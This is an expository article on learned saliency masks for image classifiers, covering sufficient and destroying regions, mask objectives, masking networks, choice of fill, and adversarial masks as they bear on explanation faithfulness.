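# Learned saliency masks: trading sharpness and size against faithfulness

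## What a learned saliency mask is and what is asked of it

A saliency mask marks the part of an input, usually an image, that a classifier relies on for its answer. It is a grid of numbers from 0 to 1, one per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 hides it. A mask is *learned* when an optimisation algorithm adjusts the grid, or the weights of a second neural network that outputs the grid, until the classifier responds to the masked image in some desired way. The technique is part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that studies why trained models produce the outputs they do.

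Accuracy alone doesn't show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) imagine a dataset in which polar bears are the only class that appears with snow. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting the snow and ignoring the bear. Its perfect score would not reveal this, but a mask that highlighted the snow would.

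### One image and one score

A trained classifier takes a photograph $X$ of some seals and outputs a probability for each class, where $f_c(X)$ is the probability of class $c$, here "seal". To test a mask, we multiply each pixel of $X$ by the mask value at the same position and run the classifier on the result. If the probability of "seal" stays high, the remaining pixels carry enough evidence for that class. If it drops sharply, the mask hid something the classifier needed. We use a *frozen classifier*, whose weights stay fixed, so any change in the probability comes from the change in the image.

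Multiplying by zero does not leave a hole in the image. It leaves a patch of constant colour, and the classifier can respond to that patch as it responds to anything else. Most methods therefore blend in a *fill* $A$, which may be a constant colour, a blurred copy of the image, noise or generated content:

$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel with mask value 0.25 becomes one quarter original and three quarters fill. The *masked-in image* $\Phi(X, M)$ keeps only the selected region. Swapping $M$ for $1-M$ gives the *masked-out image* $\Phi(X, 1-M)$, which removes that region.

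Ranking pixels by the gradient of the class score takes less computation than learning a mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that this fails even for a linear classifier $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$, because the gradient is $w$ for every image. The derivative with respect to the mask, evaluated at the mask that keeps every pixel, is $w \odot x$, which does depend on the image. Learned masks go further than either derivative because they hide many pixels together. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, describe this as the difference between sensitivity and sufficiency. A pixel can have a large gradient even when other parts of the image carry the same information.

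### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal define one region for the masked-in image and one for the masked-out image. The *smallest sufficient region* is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The *smallest destroying region* is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

In the seal photograph, the sufficient region is tiny and shows only one seal, mainly parts of its face with whiskers. A person would struggle to say what the picture is, yet the classifier is over 90% confident in "seal". The destroying region is much larger and covers the evidence for seals throughout the image.

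Redundancy in the image explains the gap. If one whiskered face is enough for the classifier, hiding it has little effect while another remains in view. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the same pattern in some images, where a small patch was enough for the classifier to recognise the object but removing that patch did not lower the classifier's confidence.

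Logic-based work on explanation makes this exact. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the answer, whatever values the other features take. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) restates a 2020 result by Ignatiev and colleagues that every minimal answer-changing set is a minimal *hitting set* of the minimal sufficient sets, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each. With three seal faces, each sufficient alone, a destroying region has to touch all three. But if features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together, changing either one changes the answer, so the destroying set is smaller than the sufficient one. Destroying regions are therefore larger when the image contains spare evidence, but not in general.

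This theorem does not automatically apply to masks, because a mask's hidden pixels are replaced with one fill or a few, not with every possible value. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that under a single fill every sufficient set still overlaps every destroying set if the classifier is *monotonic*, which here means that revealing more of the image never overturns the answer. Image classifiers are not monotonic. In their example, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, labels a small set of pixels "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and revealing the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug". An optimiser that enlarges a sufficient mask can therefore make it insufficient.

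The requirement in the definitions that the classifier be confident also matters a great deal. Kelly and Chockler used ReX, a search tool that ranks pixels without learning a mask, and required only that the top class stay the same. The sufficient sets then averaged about 4% of the image, but some kept the label with very low confidence. For one photograph, the classifier's confidence in "wash basin" fell from 0.6 on the full image to 0.04 on the sufficient pixels. When they required a set to be both sufficient and destroying, and to reproduce the original confidence exactly, the average rose to about 53%.

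The correct mask size for a photograph of a seal depends on the classifier as well as the standard of confidence. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran the same tool on 15 classifiers and found average sufficient sets of roughly 5 to 8% of the image for the ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA families, about 14% for ResNet-152 and about 24% for the older Inception networks.

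### The four-term objective

Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask that does well as both a sufficient and a destroying region. For an image $X$ and a class $c$, they look for the mask $M$ that minimises

$$L(M) = \lambda_1\,TV(M) + \lambda_2\,AV(M) - \log f_c\big(\Phi(X, M)\big) + \lambda_3\, f_c\big(\Phi(X, 1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

The first term controls smoothness. $TV$ is the *total variation*, here the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values:

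$$TV(M) = \sum_{(p,q)\in\mathcal{N}} (M_p - M_q)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ contains every pair of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically. The total variation is zero for a uniform mask, so it favours flat masks with few edges. Because the differences are squared, it also favours soft edges. A single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise in ten steps of 0.1 adds 0.1. The term is there to stop the optimiser from finding a faint, speckled mask that a person can hardly see but that wrecks the classifier's prediction. Dabkowski and Gal show such a mask making a classifier mislabel a tabby cat it had recognised confidently, even though the mask hides none of the cat.

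The second term controls area. $AV$ is the average mask value, and it pulls towards hiding everything.

The third term preserves the class by penalising masks that remove the parts of the image the classifier needs to predict $c$. It is close to zero when the classifier gives $c$ a high probability on the masked-in image (0.11 at a probability of 0.9) and grows without limit as that probability falls (2.3 at 0.1).

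The fourth term penalises any probability of $c$ that remains on the masked-out image, which encourages the mask to cover the spare evidence as well, such as the second seal, the flipper and perhaps the ice. Setting the exponent $\lambda_4$ below 1 makes the penalty more sensitive to changes at low probabilities. Reducing a leftover probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.6 with their ImageNet settings, $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, but would barely change it with $\lambda_4 = 1$.

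A mask of all ones is perfectly smooth, leaves the masked-in image identical to the original, and makes the masked-out image pure fill, so the area term is almost the only one that penalizes it. The balance of the weights is important because the preservation and destruction terms both favour a larger mask, and only the area term favours a smaller one. The other two ImageNet weights were $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-3}$, but they do not rank the terms by importance, because the terms have different scales. As written, $TV$ is a sum over all neighbouring pairs of pixels and comes to about 400 for a hard-edged square of 100 by 100 pixels, whereas $AV$ can never exceed 1.

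Fong and Vedaldi had written the two halves as separate problems. Their "deletion game" deletes as little as possible while making the score fall, by minimising $\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. Their "preservation game" keeps as little as possible while holding the score up, by minimising $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$. In the deletion game the important region is where the mask is 0, so their published maps often show $1-m$.

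### From one mask per image to a masking network

Fong and Vedaldi solved their problem separately for each picture, an approach called *per-image optimisation*, with 300 steps of gradient descent by default and no network shared across images. Dabkowski and Gal, working in parallel, objected that this is slow and that the mask overfits to its one image, so it needs a heavy smoothness penalty and comes out blurry. They instead trained the first *masking network*, on 250,000 ImageNet photographs, to output a low-loss mask in one forward pass. It processed more than a hundred images a second, but each classifier needed its own masking network. Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, applied the idea to film reviews and molecules. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network that outputs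 distinct masks for different classes in a single pass. *EXP-CAM* (2025) trains a lightweight network to output strictly binary masks, and in one example the mask keeps about 5% of the pixels while the classifier's confidence rises from 0.26 to 0.53. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) extends masking networks from images to text. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train one to rank all the pixels by importance, whereas earlier masking networks only selected a set of them. Trędowicz and colleagues returned to per-image optimisation.

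### Size, sharpness and faithfulness

People want a mask to be small, sharp and faithful, and these properties are easy to confuse. *Size* is the average mask value, or the share of pixels kept after thresholding. *Sharpness* is how abruptly the mask passes from 0 to 1, and how few pixels have values in between. A mask of 0.5 everywhere has the same average size as a mask that keeps exactly the left half of the image, but only the half-image mask has an edge, and that edge is perfectly sharp.

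Computing a mask's size and sharpness doesn't require running the classifier. A mask's *faithfulness*, by contrast, is how well it reflects what the classifier uses, whether or not it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Fong and Vedaldi make faithfulness testable by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's response to certain inputs, and defining its faithfulness as the accuracy of those predictions. A mask, for example, predicts that keeping a region will preserve the classifier's score and removing it will lower the score.

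Such tests measure only the classifier's input-output behaviour under the chosen fill. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method for assigning importance to features relies on assumptions like the choice of fill. Researchers cannot directly observe the computation inside the classifier, so they use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these can give different results across tasks and models.

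A mask can be sharp and unfaithful. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. This classifier would call a husky on snow a wolf. A mask that followed the dog's outline to the pixel would be perfectly sharp, and most viewers would approve of it. But judging by those results, the classifier should still output "wolf" for the snow without the dog, and not for the dog alone over a dark fill, so a blurry mask over the snow would be more faithful.

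Fong and Vedaldi report a case of a faithful mask with blurred edges. Their procedure learns a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarges it eightfold and blurs it, so the mask cannot trace an outline. On a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon, not the jar full of sauce. When they hid each object by hand, the score fell more for the spoon than for the jar. They suggest this is probably because spoons are more common than jars in ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures.

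Masking networks are more prone to the opposite failure, because training on thousands of photographs can teach a network what objects look like in general. When Dabkowski and Gal always gave their network the correct label during training, it learned to ignore the label and mask the dominant object in every image.

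## Choosing what the mask must preserve or destroy

The training objective decides which of the classifier's outputs a mask explains. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, write the options as a single problem:

$$\min_M\; \lambda_{\text{in}}\, L_{\text{in}}\big(f(\Phi(X,M))\big) + \lambda_{\text{out}}\, L_{\text{out}}\big(f(\Phi(X,1-M))\big) + R(M)$$

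$L_{\text{in}}$ scores the classifier's output on the masked-in image, $L_{\text{out}}$ scores its output on the masked-out image, and $R$ penalizes the mask's size and roughness. Setting one of the two weights to zero leaves a problem like Fong and Vedaldi's preservation or deletion game. The table lists the main choices for $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$, where $q$ is the list of class probabilities for the masked-out image and $g$ is an internal output of the classifier, such as the activations of one layer.

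| Purpose | Image | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a class | masked-in | $-\log f_c(\Phi(X,M))$ |
| Match all class probabilities | masked-in | $\sum_k f_k(X)\log\dfrac{f_k(X)}{f_k(\Phi(X,M))}$ |
| Match an embedding or activations | masked-in | $\lVert g(\Phi(X,M))-g(X)\rVert^2$ |
| Destroy a class | masked-out | $f_c(\Phi(X,1-M))$ |
| Destroy the evidence for every class | masked-out | $\sum_k q_k\log q_k$ |

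### Raising a probability or matching it

The preservation term keeps falling until the class probability reaches 1, even if the classifier gave the full image only 0.6. It therefore favours masks that hide evidence against the class. Kelly and Chockler found such evidence in their wash basin photograph. One set of pixels that was both sufficient and destroying had a confidence of 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. They had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the photograph to bring the confidence down to 0.6. The classifier also labelled the added pixels "wash basin" on their own, so testing them that way would not have revealed that they lower the score.

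Matching the full list of class probabilities penalises this kind of inflation. The formula in the table is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero only when the two lists are identical. Trędowicz and colleagues use a photograph of an ice-cream sundae for which a small vision transformer outputs 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Suppose a mask hid the sauce, so that "ice cream" rose to 0.95 and "chocolate sauce" fell to 0.02. The preservation term for "ice cream" would be 0.05, close to its minimum, but the KL divergence would be about 1.1. A mask that matches the full list also has to keep evidence for the runner-up classes, so it tends to be larger.

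*SSplain* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers of an eye disease in premature babies, mentions another option, averaging the loss over the classifier's own class probabilities. If the loss is $-\log f_c$, this average equals the KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on the mask, so the same mask minimizes both.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, use the KL divergence and the preservation term together. The two conflict whenever the classifier is unsure. On the sundae, the KL divergence would be lowest when the classifier gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.47, but the preservation term would be lowest at a probability of 1. In one of their examples, the mask keeps about 5% of a photograph of a dog, and the classifier is more confident than on the original, as one would expect if the preservation term outweighed the KL divergence.

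### Destroying one class or all of them

A mask can lower the probability of one class without removing everything the classifier can recognise. When Kelly and Chockler removed a sufficient and destroying set of pixels from their ladybug photograph, the label changed to "leaf beetle". The same step changed "wash basin" to "toilet seat". A term that penalises only the probability of "ladybug" would be satisfied once the label became "leaf beetle".

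The entropy term, $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$, measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its maximum is about 6.9, reached when every class gets 0.001. If the classifier gave "leaf beetle" 0.9 and spread the rest evenly, the entropy would be only about 1.0, so the optimiser would keep hiding the beetle. Maximising entropy therefore pushes towards larger masks that cover features shared between classes. It also makes the mask less specific to the class in question, because in a photograph of a dog on a sofa the entropy stays low until the mask covers the sofa as well.

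A uniform output is also an odd target, because a classifier may not give equal probabilities even to an image with no content. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) instead defines a set of features as *necessary* if removing it returns the output to the classifier's average over a reference set of inputs. If that average favours some classes, an entropy term will reward leftover pixels that happen to cancel this bias, even though they are unrelated to the object.

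The same work gives a reason to combine preservation with destruction. A sufficient set can omit important features, as with the second and third seals, and neither condition alone reveals this. The combined objective is $\alpha\Delta_{\text{suf}} + (1-\alpha)\Delta_{\text{nec}}$, where $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ is the distance between the output on the kept features and the original output, and $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ is the distance between the output on the remaining features and the reference average. If the total is $\epsilon$, the first distance is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and the second at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and a total of 0.05, the sufficiency error cannot exceed about 0.06, but the necessity error could be as large as 0.5.

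Requiring a mask to be both sufficient and necessary need not make it much larger. If the best sufficient set has $\tau_1$ features and the best necessary set has $\tau_2$, the theorem guarantees a set that meets both conditions with fewer than $\tau_1+\tau_2$ features, because the two sets overlap. The proof assumes that a set that meets either condition still meets it when features are added. Image classifiers are not monotonic in this way, so the bound is only a guide for them.

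### Single and combined objectives on ImageNet

Phang and colleagues compared the class-based and entropy terms using a ResNet-50 classifier. They varied one design choice at a time and carried the best option into the next round. They started with the objective, then moved to the classifier layers that feed the masking network, the fill, and binary masks. For the comparison, they held out 50,000 ImageNet training images, 50 per class, and ran a random search over the penalty weights and the learning rate for each objective.

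They chose the best objectives by *localisation error*, the percentage of images in which a box drawn around the mask fails to match a human-drawn box around the object. Using a box around the whole image gives an error of 50.9%. They ran every objective twice, once with a frozen classifier and once with a pool of classifiers that they kept training on masked images.

| Objective | Error, frozen | Average mask, frozen | Error, retrained | Average mask, retrained |
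|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve class | 39.8 | 11.2% | 40.3 | 60.7% |
| Destroy class | 41.2 | 33.6% | 34.0 | 50.8% |
| Maximise entropy | 39.7 | 57.8% | 34.3 | 51.0% |
| Preserve class + destroy class | 38.0 | 11.6% | 33.8 | 52.1% |
| Preserve class + maximise entropy | 35.7 | 35.5% | 33.4 | 47.1% |

Preserving the class on the masked-in image while maximising entropy on the masked-out image gave the lowest error with both frozen and retrained classifiers. It beat the best single objective by 4 points with a frozen classifier, but by only 0.6 with retrained classifiers. The smaller gain could be noise, since Phang and colleagues give one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs.

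In Phang and colleagues' table, the three single objectives are within 1.5 points of each other, even though the paper describes both masked-out objectives as performing extremely poorly with a frozen classifier.

The errors also don't reflect large differences between the masks. With the frozen classifier, preserving the class and maximising entropy have almost the same error, although one mask keeps 11% of the image on average and the other 58%. This can happen because a box around a few scattered parts of an object can fit as well as a box around all of it. The pixel-level overlap score (F1, where higher is better) is 21.7 for preserving the class and 60.6 for maximising entropy.

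Most of the mask sizes are not directly comparable because the search produced different penalties for different objectives. The exceptions are the frozen-classifier runs for preserving and for destroying the class, which ended up with the same size and smoothness weights. Destroying the class took three times the area that preserving it did (33.6% against 11.2%). This fits the seal photograph, where a small region is enough to preserve the class but destroying it takes a large one.

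Localisation error is low when a mask finds the object, whether or not the classifier uses that object. If a classifier recognises a wolf by the snow behind it, a faithful mask over the snow would count as a failure. Phang and colleagues also report a score that depends on the classifier's output. They crop the image to the mask's box, enlarge the crop, run the classifier on it, and combine the crop's area with the probability of the true class. Lower scores are better. With a frozen classifier, the combined objectives again scored best, at 0.07 with entropy and 0.08 with class destruction, but destroying the class alone scored 0.09, so this measure supports the combination much less strongly than localisation error does.

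The comparison is also limited because Phang and colleagues chose the objective before they varied the fill, and did not compare objectives under other fills. An objective that performs worse when hidden pixels are filled with a constant colour might do better with blur.

### Making the mask depend on the class

Most photographs contain evidence for several classes, and a useful masking network should be able to show the evidence for each. Dabkowski and Gal give their network the class as a second input. Their first version did not use the class, probably because a label that is always correct during training adds little to what the network can work out from the image.

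To solve this, Dabkowski and Gal supplied a fake label in 30% of training cases and applied only the area penalty there. The network can lower its loss on a fake label only by outputting an empty mask, so it has to use the label to tell when an empty mask is right. After training, the network output no mask for "Irish setter" on a photograph without one, and for "desk" it hid the cat in the picture. The masks for "ski" and "bearskin" included some of the surroundings. Dabkowski and Gal suggest that the classifier needs supporting evidence to recognise these classes.

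The trick makes masks class-specific but somewhat less faithful, because training ignores the classifier's output when the label is fake. Suppose a classifier outputs a high probability of "polar bear" for any snowy slope. A faithful "polar bear" mask for a photograph of a skier on such a slope would mark the snow, but when "polar bear" is the fake label, the network is trained to mark nothing. Drawing fake labels only from classes to which the classifier gives almost no probability would avoid this conflict.

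Stalder and colleagues need no class input, since their network outputs a mask for every class. During training they merge the masks of all classes present in the photograph into a *target mask*, taking the largest value at each pixel, and merge the rest into a *non-target mask*. Because a photograph can contain several classes, they use binary cross-entropy as the preservation term:

$$L_c = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big([k\in Y]\log p_k + [k\notin Y]\log(1-p_k)\Big)$$

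$C$ is the number of classes, $Y$ is the set of classes present, $p$ is the classifier's output on the image with only the target mask's region kept, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a photograph of a rider on a horse, the kept pixels must give high scores to "person" and "horse" and low scores to all other classes. The second half of the formula penalises a mask that keeps evidence for classes not in the picture.

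The loss on the masked-out image is the negative entropy, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \tilde p_k\log\tilde p_k$, where $\tilde p$ is the classifier's output on that image. This suits photographs with several objects better than it suits ImageNet, because the target mask should cover every labelled object and the background should contain no evidence for any class. An area penalty on the non-target mask pushes the masks of absent classes towards zero.

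The network has to learn from other photographs that the rider belongs in the "person" mask and the horse in the "horse" mask, because in these two terms the classifier only receives images made with the merged mask. If the "horse" mask also covered people, the area penalty would increase the loss on every photograph of people without horses. The network would get no such signal for two classes that always appeared together.

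The same applies to objects without a class of their own. In one photograph, the "train" mask includes the tracks, and so do the maps from all the other methods that Stalder and colleagues compared. They conclude that the classifier uses tracks as evidence for trains because most of its training images of trains contain them. The agreement between methods supports this reading. The methods agree less on a horse photograph, where Stalder and colleagues' mask spreads to the bars below the animal but four of the other methods highlight mainly the objects.

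### Class probabilities, embeddings and patch tokens

A mask can preserve a classifier's class probabilities or anything the classifier computes before them. Trędowicz and colleagues, who optimise a separate mask for each image, compare three targets while keeping the rest of their procedure unchanged: the probability of a class; the *CLS embedding*, a single vector in which a vision transformer summarises the whole image; and the *patch tokens*, one vector for each small square of the image. In each case they minimise the squared difference between the target's values on the original and masked-in images.

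On the sundae photograph, the mask for "ice cream" has a budget of 1.6% of the image and falls on the white scoop. The mask for "chocolate sauce" has a budget of 1.4% and falls on the brown drizzle. The mask for the embedding has a budget of 10.5% and covers both, because the embedding carries information about everything the classifier might predict, and preserving it requires evidence for both classes.

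Averaged over ten images, the class probability again needed the smallest budget, but the order of the other two targets depended on the architecture. Across two vision transformers and two ConvNeXt networks, the budget was 1.0 to 1.7% for the class probability and 6.3 to 8.5% for the patch tokens. The embedding needed 8.6 and 11.3% in the transformers but only 2.0 and 2.8% in the ConvNeXts, where the equivalent vector is a pooled summary. Patch-token masks spread across the object because each token represents its own part of the image, and keeping one part does little to preserve the tokens for the others.

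These budgets measure only roughly how much evidence each target needs. Trędowicz and colleagues used the same area weight throughout, but the squared error of one probability cannot exceed 1, while the error of an embedding has no upper limit. The area penalty may therefore have a stronger effect on the class-probability masks. The masks also preserve some targets better than others. With a blurred fill, the cosine similarity between the masked and original images, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.90 to 0.92 for the embeddings but only 0.69 to 0.84 for the patch tokens.

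Suhail and colleagues go further into the network and match activations at five layers of a ResNet-18:

$$L_{\text{act}} = \sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\, d\big(\phi_\ell(X),\phi_\ell(M\odot X)\big)$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$, $d$ is the mean squared error, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the layer's weight. Matching the activations is meant to make it harder for a mask to preserve the answer by triggering a different computation. But activations in early layers describe small neighbourhoods of pixels, including background that later layers ignore, so matching them exactly would require keeping almost the whole image.

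Their masks are nevertheless tiny, about 2% of the pixels for a photograph of one otter, because they weight the area penalty heavily. A mask that small is unlikely to match the early layers closely, and they show no run without the activation term, so its contribution is unclear. One example hints at an effect, since their masks cover each animal in a photograph with several otters. In scenes such as a basket of strawberries, Trędowicz and colleagues found that their own masks covered only one or a few of the objects, because those were enough to preserve the output. Activations record where things are as well as what they are, which would explain why matching them leads the masks to cover every otter.

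Richer targets, such as embeddings or activations, are therefore risky for explaining a label, because the mask may mark pixels that affect the classifier's internal state but not its answer. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) matches embeddings while training the classifier together with the masking network, so the loss can fall because the classifier's embeddings have changed, even if the mask has not improved.

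### The true label or the classifier's own answer

Terms that refer to a class require a choice of class, such as the true label or the predicted label. These two are the same when the classifier is right. If it labels a husky on snow as a wolf, a preservation term for "husky" will probably put the mask on the dog, supporting an answer the classifier did not give, while a term for "wolf" should put it on the snow that caused the mistake.

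Suhail and colleagues use the predicted class, and in two of their examples that class is wrong. The classifier labelled a wooden toilet seat "paint brush", and the mask fell almost entirely on a decorative print on the seat. It labelled a stinkhorn mushroom "goldfish", and the mask included background as well as the fungus. Two examples are weak evidence, but the first suggests that the print caused the error, which one could test by painting over it.

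Stalder and colleagues chose true labels over the classifier's predictions, mainly so that objects the classifier misses still get a mask during training. Predictions also require a threshold when an image can have several classes. They accept that predictions might work better for a classifier that often produces false positives on its training images, which theirs seldom did.

When a classifier is nearly perfect on its training images, the two choices are almost equivalent during training, but the masking network learns from very few of the classifier's mistakes. Its masks for mistakes on new photographs are therefore extrapolated from correct answers. Training the masking network on images that the classifier was not trained on would give it more mistakes to learn from.

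True labels also cause a problem on images the classifier gets wrong. If the true class has a probability of 0.001 on the masked-in image, the preservation term is 6.9, about 65 times its value at a probability of 0.9. Misclassified images can therefore contribute disproportionately to the loss, and they push the network towards any pattern that raises the true class's probability, including artefacts.

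Phang and colleagues use the true label in the loss but do not give it to the masking network, since users often want explanations for images without labels. Their network outputs a single mask, so for the misclassified husky a user cannot tell whether the mask concerns "husky" or "wolf". Loss terms that match the output distribution, an embedding or activations avoid this problem because they use the classifier's response to the full image as the reference, whether or not that response is correct. A class-specific network can also help, since a user can request the "wolf" and "husky" masks separately and compare them. This only works if the network has not been trained to leave the "wolf" mask empty when the photograph contains no wolf.

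## Replacing the hidden pixels

Every loss term in the previous section depends on the classifier's output when part of the image is hidden, and that output depends on the fill as well as the remaining pixels. Dabkowski and Gal call the evidence that a fill adds *introduced evidence*. For example, painting a region green may add evidence for grass, which could raise the probability of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes.

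The blending formula for an image $X$, a mask $M$ and a fill $A$ can be rearranged to show what hiding does:

$$\Phi(X,M) = X\odot M + A\odot(1-M) = X + (1-M)\odot(A-X)$$

Hiding a pixel moves its value some fraction of the way from the original image to the fill. The fill therefore limits which changes a mask can make.

### Adversarial masks

The faint, speckled mask that made a classifier mislabel a tabby cat is an *adversarial mask*, meaning one that changes the classifier's answer without hiding any object. Such masks are easy to find when the fill is a constant colour, because almost every pixel differs from that colour and an unsmoothed mask can shift each pixel by a different amount.

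A linear classifier shows how small shifts add up. Suppose the log-odds of "cat" depend on a weighted sum of 224 by 224 grey pixels, all with the value 0.5. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. If the fill value is zero, a mask of 0.98 on the positive-weight pixels and 1 elsewhere darkens each of those pixels by 0.01, which a person would not notice. Each change lowers the log-odds by only 0.0001, but about 25,000 of them together lower the log-odds by 2.5, enough to cut a probability of 0.9 to about 0.42. A uniform mask of 0.98 would have no effect, because the changes would cancel out. The attack works only if the mask varies from pixel to pixel, so smoothness penalties such as total variation help.

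A blurred fill is harder to exploit. When $A$ is a blurred copy of $X$, the difference $A-X$ contains only the detail that blurring removes. In a clear sky this difference is almost zero, so no mask can change the sky much. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant and noise fills created artefacts more easily than blur did. With a constant fill, one of their masks added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole.

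The objective also affects how many artefacts appear. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) found more artefacts when they optimised masks to lower a class's score than when they optimised them to preserve it, especially when a constant colour replaced the hidden pixels. They suspect that lowering the score is easier because a mask can do so by raising the score of any of ImageNet's 999 other classes.

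Smoothing does not fully solve the problem. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) used a total variation penalty and still found masks that supported wrong answers. On one small photograph of a bird, the classifier gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. The researchers optimised a mask for "frog", then started from a grey image and restored the photograph's pixels in the mask's order of importance. The probability of "frog", averaged over all numbers of restored pixels, was 0.71. Every visible pixel came from the bird photograph, so the positions of the grey pixels must have carried some of the signal.

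### What survives under each fill

| Fill | Evidence that survives | Distance from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | The outline of the hidden region | Far, because of large flat areas with hard edges |
| Blur | Colours, large shapes and the layout of the scene | Moderate, and greater for stronger blur |
| Noise | The outline of the hidden region | Far, because photographs rarely contain such texture |
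| Generated content | Anything the generator can infer from the visible pixels | Small if the generator is good |
| Another photograph (a *distractor*) | The outline, plus the distractor's own objects | Natural textures, but in an unnatural collage |

Blurring keeps the hidden pixels close to the original image, so it resists adversarial masks but removes evidence poorly. Dabkowski and Gal note that it works badly on scenes with few fine details, such as a seashore or mountains. A stronger blur helps only up to a point. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off in which a slight blur adds almost no artefacts but removes very little information, while a very strong blur resembles a constant colour.

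Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much their masks depended on blur. They learned masks that preserve a class probability when a mostly blurred fill replaces the hidden pixels, then tested the same masks with blur and with grey. Across ten photographs, the average probability was 0.93 with blur and 0.68 with grey. It fell from 0.93 to 0.34 for a spaniel and from 1.00 to 0.26 for a coucal, a kind of bird, but stayed at 0.97 for a carousel.

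Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the drop to the context that blur preserves. If they are right, the spaniel mask is sufficient only when a blurred spaniel surrounds it. The grey fill could also have introduced evidence against "spaniel". Running the classifier on the photograph with every pixel blurred would help separate these explanations.

### Mixing blur with noisy colour

Dabkowski and Gal generate a new fill every time they apply a mask during training. Half the time it is a copy of the photograph under a strong Gaussian blur ($\sigma = 10$), and otherwise it is a random colour with Gaussian noise added. A pattern that fools the classifier over blur will probably fail over a noisy colour, so the masking network cannot rely on either fill. The coloured fills also remove the large shapes that blur leaves behind. Dabkowski and Gal report that this greatly improved their masks.

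Mixing fills does not prevent artefacts without enough smoothing. Fong and Vedaldi optimised one mask under constant, noise and blur fills together, but with a tenth of their usual smoothness weight, and it added elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup.

### Generating plausible content

Chang and colleagues object that constant colours, blur and noise all test the classifier on images unlike its training data. They would rather know what the classifier would output, on average, if the hidden pixels were unknown:

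$$p(c\mid x_{\text{vis}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{hid}}\sim p(x_{\text{hid}}\mid x_{\text{vis}})}\big[p(c\mid x_{\text{hid}},x_{\text{vis}})\big]$$

Here $x_{\text{vis}}$ is the visible part of the image and $x_{\text{hid}}$ is the hidden part. The formula averages the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly be in the hidden region. Chang and colleagues approximate this average with CA-GAN, a neural network that fills in missing regions to match their surroundings. CA-GAN requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, so they learn a probability of keeping each pixel and sample masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities. They optimise the probabilities separately for each photograph, which takes about a minute.

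Chang and colleagues also hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and compared six ways of filling them in. The classifier gave the true class a higher probability when CA-GAN or another neural generator filled in the pixels than when the fill was a constant colour, blur, noise or a local average of visible pixels. Since removing random pixels should not remove the object, the researchers take this as a sign that generated content is closer to natural images.

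The same result points to the risk that the generator restores what the mask hid. If a mask keeps a dog's ear and the generator fills in the rest of the head, the classifier's confidence depends partly on generated pixels. The formula allows this, because an ear does make a dog likely. But the mask then reflects what the generator has learned about dogs as well as what the classifier has learned.

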